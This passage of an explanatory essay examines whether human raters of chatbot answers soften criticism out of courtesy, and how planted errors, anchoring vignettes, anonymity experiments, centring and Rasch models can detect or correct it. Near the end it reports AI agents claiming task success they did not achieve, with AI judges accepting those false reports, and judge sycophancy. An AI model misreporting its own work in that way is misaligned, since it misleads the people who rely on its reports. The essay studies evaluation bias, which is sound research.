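The evidence for a cultural cause is weaker still. The ELEPHANT results cover only English, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the theories of face behind the test are too Western. Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, showed a weaker preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's data. But the datasets also differed in their requests, answers and rating tasks, so this doesn't show that international raters are franker.

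One way to look for a cultural cause is to train copies of one model on ratings from different countries and compare their outputs. Ratings can, in principle, transmit hidden preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a model trained on the choices of an AI judge that favored a particular animal tended to favor that animal too, and reversing the choices had the opposite effect. But the experimenters selected the AI judge's preference, and human courtesy may be more varied and harder to transmit.

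Informal tests of whether raters' nationality leaves such traces deserve little weight so far, because they have used only a few hundred comparisons per country and a very small model. If copies of the model trained on different countries' ratings differ slightly in punctuation or length, the cause may be chance variation between training runs or the subjects that people in each country discussed, especially if raters held their own conversations, as they did in PRISM. Finding no difference is equally inconclusive, because so few ratings may not be enough to change what the model learned from its original training text. For a more convincing test, researchers would give raters in every country the same pairs, train several copies on each country's choices, and check whether copies from different countries differ more than copies from the same one. They would also need to measure how the copies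 deliver criticism, since a model could learn its raters' tact without their opinions.

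## Testing for withheld criticism and correcting it

Suppose a rater gives a flawed answer 5 out of 7. The rater may have thought it deserved a 3 and softened the mark, or may have thought it deserved a 5. The recorded mark is the same in both cases, and collecting more marks of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

Health surveys have a similar problem. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, point out that people's ratings of their own health make Indonesia and Nepal look far healthier than France and Spain, where people live much longer. Researchers can check what people say about their eyesight with an eye test, but developers have no such instrument for how clear or helpful a chatbot's answer is. A test for withheld criticism therefore has to add something to ordinary ratings, such as a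 known error in the answer or a change in who will see the ratings.

### Why repeating the question isn't enough

If a rater's mark is y = a + b × q, where q is the private judgement, measurement invariance means that a and b are the same in every group. A common test for *differential item functioning* matches people from two groups who gave the same total score, then checks whether the groups still answer any question differently. If raters from two countries give the same total across accuracy, clarity and tone, but those from one country consistently give higher marks for tone, they probably translate their private judgement of tone into a mark differently.

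This test misses leniency that affects every question. If raters in one country add a point to every answer, matching raters by total score pairs them with raters elsewhere who sincerely gave higher marks, and no question stands out. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, criticise the related practice of checking each question against the average of the others, because each question is assumed to be sound when the others are checked but not when it is checked itself.

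Asking the same question twice catches careless raters, because they contradict themselves. It misses a rater who always adds a point to be polite, because that rater gives the same mark both times. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes an extreme case among AI judges, in which a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would get a perfect score on a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how groups use the criteria, or interviewing raters about what they think the criteria mean.

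### Opposite questions and planted errors

Pairs of oppositely worded questions reveal a habit of agreeing, but courteous raters can easily pass this test. Someone who wants to please the developer agrees that the chatbot is clear and disagrees that it is confusing, as would someone who sincerely likes it. The questions are also hard to write. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas warn that people may interpret a reversed question differently rather than just agree with it. They also report that two common measures of acquiescence, one using questions added for the purpose and one using the survey's existing questions, barely correlate.

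Planted errors come closer to testing for courtesy, as long as the instructions say how an error should be scored. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reprint the instructions OpenAI gave to people who rated summaries on a seven-point scale. A summary that said anything not in the original text, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A developer could add a false sentence to a good summary and count how many raters gave it a 6 or 7 for accuracy, which would break the rule regardless of the rater's taste.

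The rater might have missed the false sentence. To check, the developer could show the summary again after the rating and ask the rater to underline anything the original doesn't support. A rater who gives a 7 and then underlines the false sentence may have noticed it the first time and let it pass. But knowing there may be an error makes it easier to find, so the developer should also give the underlining task to people who haven't rated the summary, to see how easily they find the error.

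Employers already plant test items, but usually to check competence. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, required raters to choose correctly in at least nine of ten pairs where one answer was easily recognisable as better. A very polite rater could pass, because choosing the better answer isn't rude. Planted errors also work best for facts, since raters everywhere can agree that a date is wrong. They are less useful for tone, where courtesy might matter most, because a curt reply may be a fault in one country and normal in another.

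### Examples that everyone scores

King and colleagues developed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election.

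Respondents also read vignettes about five people who lacked clean drinking water and rated how much say each one had. The vignettes ranged from Alison, whose favoured candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

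A developer could do something similar by having every rater score one poor and one good reference answer. A simplified version of King and colleagues' method then gives the position of any other answer:

position = (mark − mark for poor reference) / (mark for good reference − mark for poor reference)

Suppose a blunt rater scores the references 2 and 6, and a new answer 4. A more cautious rater scores the references 4 and 6, and the new answer 5. Both put the new answer halfway between the references, at 0.5, so the difference in how they use the scale disappears.

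The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing they are really rating. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees the vignettes as showing the same level of the quality being measured. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested both assumptions using World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and a smaller American survey. The evidence on response consistency was encouraging, but people in different countries and social classes seemed to see different levels of health in the same vignettes. The researchers concluded that these vignettes didn't make people's health ratings comparable.

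*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* found that the method's two assumptions conflict to some degree, because more detail can help respondents understand a vignette in the same way but may make the invented person less like them.

Raters who withhold criticism may mark the reference answers frankly if the developer says they are invented examples, and soften only their marks for real answers. The correction would then leave the softening in place. If the developer presents the references as real, raters may soften those marks too, and the correction can remove the softening. But it would also remove any sincere difference in how good the raters thought the references were.

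### An experiment that could identify face

Randomly assigning raters to give their names or remain anonymous makes it possible to test for withheld criticism without knowing what score each answer deserves. The two groups should have similar tastes on average, so a difference between their scores can be attributed to the naming. This works only if raters believe the promise of anonymity. Lelkes and colleagues' results suggest that anonymity may also make people careless, so the raters need to score sound answers as well as flawed ones.

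A more decisive experiment would compare two groups of raters, such as people from two countries. Within each group, half the raters, chosen at random, would attach their names to their marks. A random half of the named raters and a random half of the anonymous ones would see a member of the team that built the chatbot reading their marks live over a video link. The rest would know that nobody from the team will ever see their marks. Everyone would rate the same answers in the same format, and half the answers would contain planted errors. A university would hire the raters for a single session and pay them in full beforehand, to reduce any fear of losing work.

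If face mattered more in group A than in group B, the average marks for flawed answers might look like these invented figures on a seven-point scale:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, team absent | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Anonymous, team present | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Named, team absent | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Named, team present | 4.6 | 3.4 |

In group A, the team's presence raises marks by 0.2 points when raters are anonymous and by 1.0 when they are named, a difference of 0.8. In group B, that difference is only 0.2. Face-saving should produce this pattern because named raters have to criticise the team's work in front of it. The 0.6-point gap between the groups would indicate a cultural difference in face-saving. Marks for the sound answers should change much less.

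If the groups differed only in taste, group A's marks would be higher by about the same amount in all four conditions. Fear of the employer should affect named raters whether or not the team is watching, and could make them stricter if they think the university wants faults found. Raters who hope to work for the developer might still flatter the team, so the organisers should make clear that the session can't lead to a job.

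The gap of 0.4 between anonymous raters with no audience is harder to explain. It may come from different standards, or from a habit of courtesy strong enough to persist when nobody is watching, which would be consistent with Gu's account of politeness as a social norm. The underlining task could help distinguish the two. If raters in group A find the planted errors as easily as those in group B but break the rule about the maximum mark more often, a milder standard probably doesn't explain the gap.

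If individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of one point, the experiment would need about 175 raters in each of the eight combinations, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.6.

### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction, *centring*, subtracts a rater's average mark from each of their marks. If two raters score the same four answers and one adds a point to every score, centring removes the extra point.

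| | Marks | Average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt rater | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |
| Lenient rater | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |

Centring removes only the rater's leniency. Dividing the centred marks by the spread of that rater's marks, as the researchers did with the ratings of AI-generated music, gives a *z-score*.

Now suppose two equally frank raters score different answers, and one of them happens to receive worse ones.

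| | Marks | Average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with good answers | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Rater with poor answers | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

Centring has erased a true difference of four points between the average quality of the two sets of answers. The best of the poor answers, which deserved a 3, now scores 1, while an answer that deserved a 5 scores −1. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that raters of AI-generated images gave different average scores, and cautions that some may have judged correctly but received unusually good or bad images.

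Other ways of rescaling have the same weakness. *ReasonEdit* (2026) converts each mark into a percentile among that rater's marks before training a reward model. This preserves each rater's ranking of the answers, but it treats a rater's top mark the same whether the answers that rater saw were good or poor.

Giving raters comparable work is a better solution. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used real ratings to simulate many evaluations of translation systems. They strongly recommend that the same rater judge every system's translation of a document, so that no system benefits from a lenient rater. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most clearly in evaluations that didn't follow their other advice.

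If raters in every country score the same answers, centring no longer mixes up the effects of lenient raters and good answers. But, as with the music ratings, it still removes any sincere difference in satisfaction between countries. Psychologists have used such corrections for decades. Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, reviewed cross-cultural studies from 1970 to 2002 and found that the corrections had become more common in the 1990s. Fischer classified the methods by whether they use averages or spreads, and by whether those figures come from an individual, a group or a whole culture.

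The dispute over whether to remove response styles applies to these corrections too. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, who favour removing them, advise using several methods because their results may differ. Smith and colleagues note that the World Values Survey does not adjust for response styles, which implicitly treats a tendency to agree as part of the values it studies. A developer who only wants to know which of two models the same raters prefer can safely centre their marks.

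### Estimating each rater's severity

A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that can be written as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − d − s − t_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an answer mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. The answer's quality is q, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is d, and the rater's severity is s. The last term, t_k, is the rater's own threshold for moving up to mark k, which helps separate harsh raters from those who avoid the ends of the scale. If the other terms add to zero, a rater with s = 0 is equally likely to give "good" and "fair", while a lenient rater with s = −1 is 2.7 times as likely to give "good" as "fair".

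Unlike centring, the model can adjust for some raters having received worse answers, but only if the sets of answers they scored overlap. If A and B scored some of the same answers, and B and C scored others in common, the model can compare A with C through B. If two countries' raters scored no answers in common, the model can't distinguish strict raters from poor answers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. T5, which was trained on example summaries rather than human feedback, had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. One of them had received many of its ratings from severe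 raters.

The new ranking needs confirmation. An analysis of all 19 sources together didn't work, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source separately, which makes comparisons between sources less secure. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

A *multilevel model* can add an effect for each rater's country, as Saakyan and colleagues did with safety ratings, but neither their model nor a Rasch model can separate courtesy from a sincerely lenient standard. Both also measure severity relative to other raters. If all 15 raters added a point to every score, the model would attribute it to better summaries or easier criteria. Summaries with planted errors and a fixed maximum mark could help reveal this shared leniency. Mishra and colleagues add that people often use scales in ways too complicated to describe with a simple shift and stretch.

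### Changing the rater's task

A developer can also try to prevent softened marks with a detailed scoring guide, or *rubric*, which makes softening harder to justify. OpenAI gave raters a specific rule for false statements, but its guide for overall quality defines a 4 only as "an okay representation" with much room for improvement. Raters agreed slightly more about accuracy than about overall quality, with scores of 0.50 and 0.47 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. This is weak evidence for rubrics because the difference is small and the two questions cover different subjects. If a rubric overrides a real difference in what people find helpful, raters will agree more, but their marks won't reflect what they think.

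Professional evaluators of translations often mark errors instead of giving a grade. In the method that Riley and colleagues studied, raters highlight each error, choose its type and mark it as major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score, so the rater never has to decide whether the translation as a whole is "poor". *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) still calls this method the state of the art.

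The professional translators in Riley and colleagues' data differed in harshness, with some marking an error as minor and others marking the same error as major. If a major error takes off five points and a minor one takes off one, marking a major error as minor raises the translation's score by four points. A courteous rater can also leave an error unmarked, but the developer can see which sentences the rater treated as error-free and check whether other raters marked errors in them.

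Riley and colleagues also tested a correction that gives more weight to raters who mark more errors. They reasoned that expert raters often miss real errors but seldom mark ones that aren't there. If some raters mark fewer errors out of politeness, this correction would reduce the influence of that politeness, but it would also reward anyone who invents errors.

Asking raters "What is the most important thing to fix in this answer?" can make criticism seem more normal than asking "Is anything wrong?", because the question already presumes a fault. Survey designers have long worded questions to make unfavourable answers sound acceptable, but the effect on ratings of AI answers is uncertain. Raters may invent a problem because the form asks for one, so it should let them say that nothing needs fixing. The developer should also include some faultless answers to see how often raters criticise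 them.

Secure pay removes a reason for raters to guess what the employer wants, though it shouldn't change how they feel about a user or an engineer. Current hiring practices can make raters' pay feel less secure. *HREF* accepted only people whose approval rate on the recruitment platform Prolific was over 99%, and paid them $16 an hour. People with such records have a lot to lose from a few rejections. A developer could promise not to reject any work from people it has already trained, and use planted errors to decide who needs more training instead of who gets paid.

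### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

AI judges can be lenient even though they have no face or job to protect. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

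A judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept most invalid feedback. Suppose 925 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are valid, close to the proportion in the study. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid pieces and rejects 25% of the invalid ones will be right about 91% of the time, but it will accept about 56 of the 75 invalid pieces.

Letting any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback raised the share of invalid feedback they caught from 19.2%, under a majority vote, to 30.9%. Jain and colleagues did better by estimating each judge's leniency from a small set of human verdicts. Their correction uses the formula

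share accepted = g × v + (1 − g) × w

Here g is the true share of valid feedback, v is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and w is the share of invalid feedback that it accepts. In the example, the judge accepts 94.4% of all feedback, with v = 0.96 and w = 0.75. Solving for g gives the true figure, 92.5%. With human verdicts on five models' feedback, the full method estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points.

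The same calculation could correct human ratings, using planted errors to estimate w. This would give a better estimate of how often a model makes mistakes, but it wouldn't identify which accepted answers were bad, so it is more useful for testing a model than for training one. The correction also assumes that raters treat planted errors like real ones.

Newer AI judges are still lenient in some tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether another AI has completed a task on a computer. Overall, they wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. The ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges, and a few, including GPT-5.2, leaned towards strictness. The judges relied much more on the other AI's account of its work than on screenshots, so they often missed failures that ended with a claim of success. Their leniency therefore seems to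 come more from trusting false reports than from politeness.

Other biases persist in capable judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 of them, including sycophancy, and found that most judges were severely biased in many ways. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges were less affected by the order of two answers, but one still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Adding more AI judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes, just as hiring more human raters doesn't remove a courtesy norm they all share.

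AI judges may have inherited some of their leniency from human ratings, since developers train many of them partly on human preferences, but none of these studies traced the leniency to that source. A judge can also pass bad work because it can't detect what is wrong, which plausibly explains some of the mistakes about students' programs. AI judges also don't simply copy how people use rating scales. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied Rasch models to nine AI models' ratings of hate speech and found that they differed systematically from human raters in severity and scale use.

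Developers often choose an AI judge by how closely it matches human verdicts, which could reintroduce the raters' politeness bias. Suppose raters reviewed 100 answers and politely passed 10 that contained errors. If two judges matched the raters on the other 90, one that caught all 10 errors would score 90% agreement, while one that missed them all would score 100%. Testing the judges on answers with deliberately planted errors would instead rank the first one higher.
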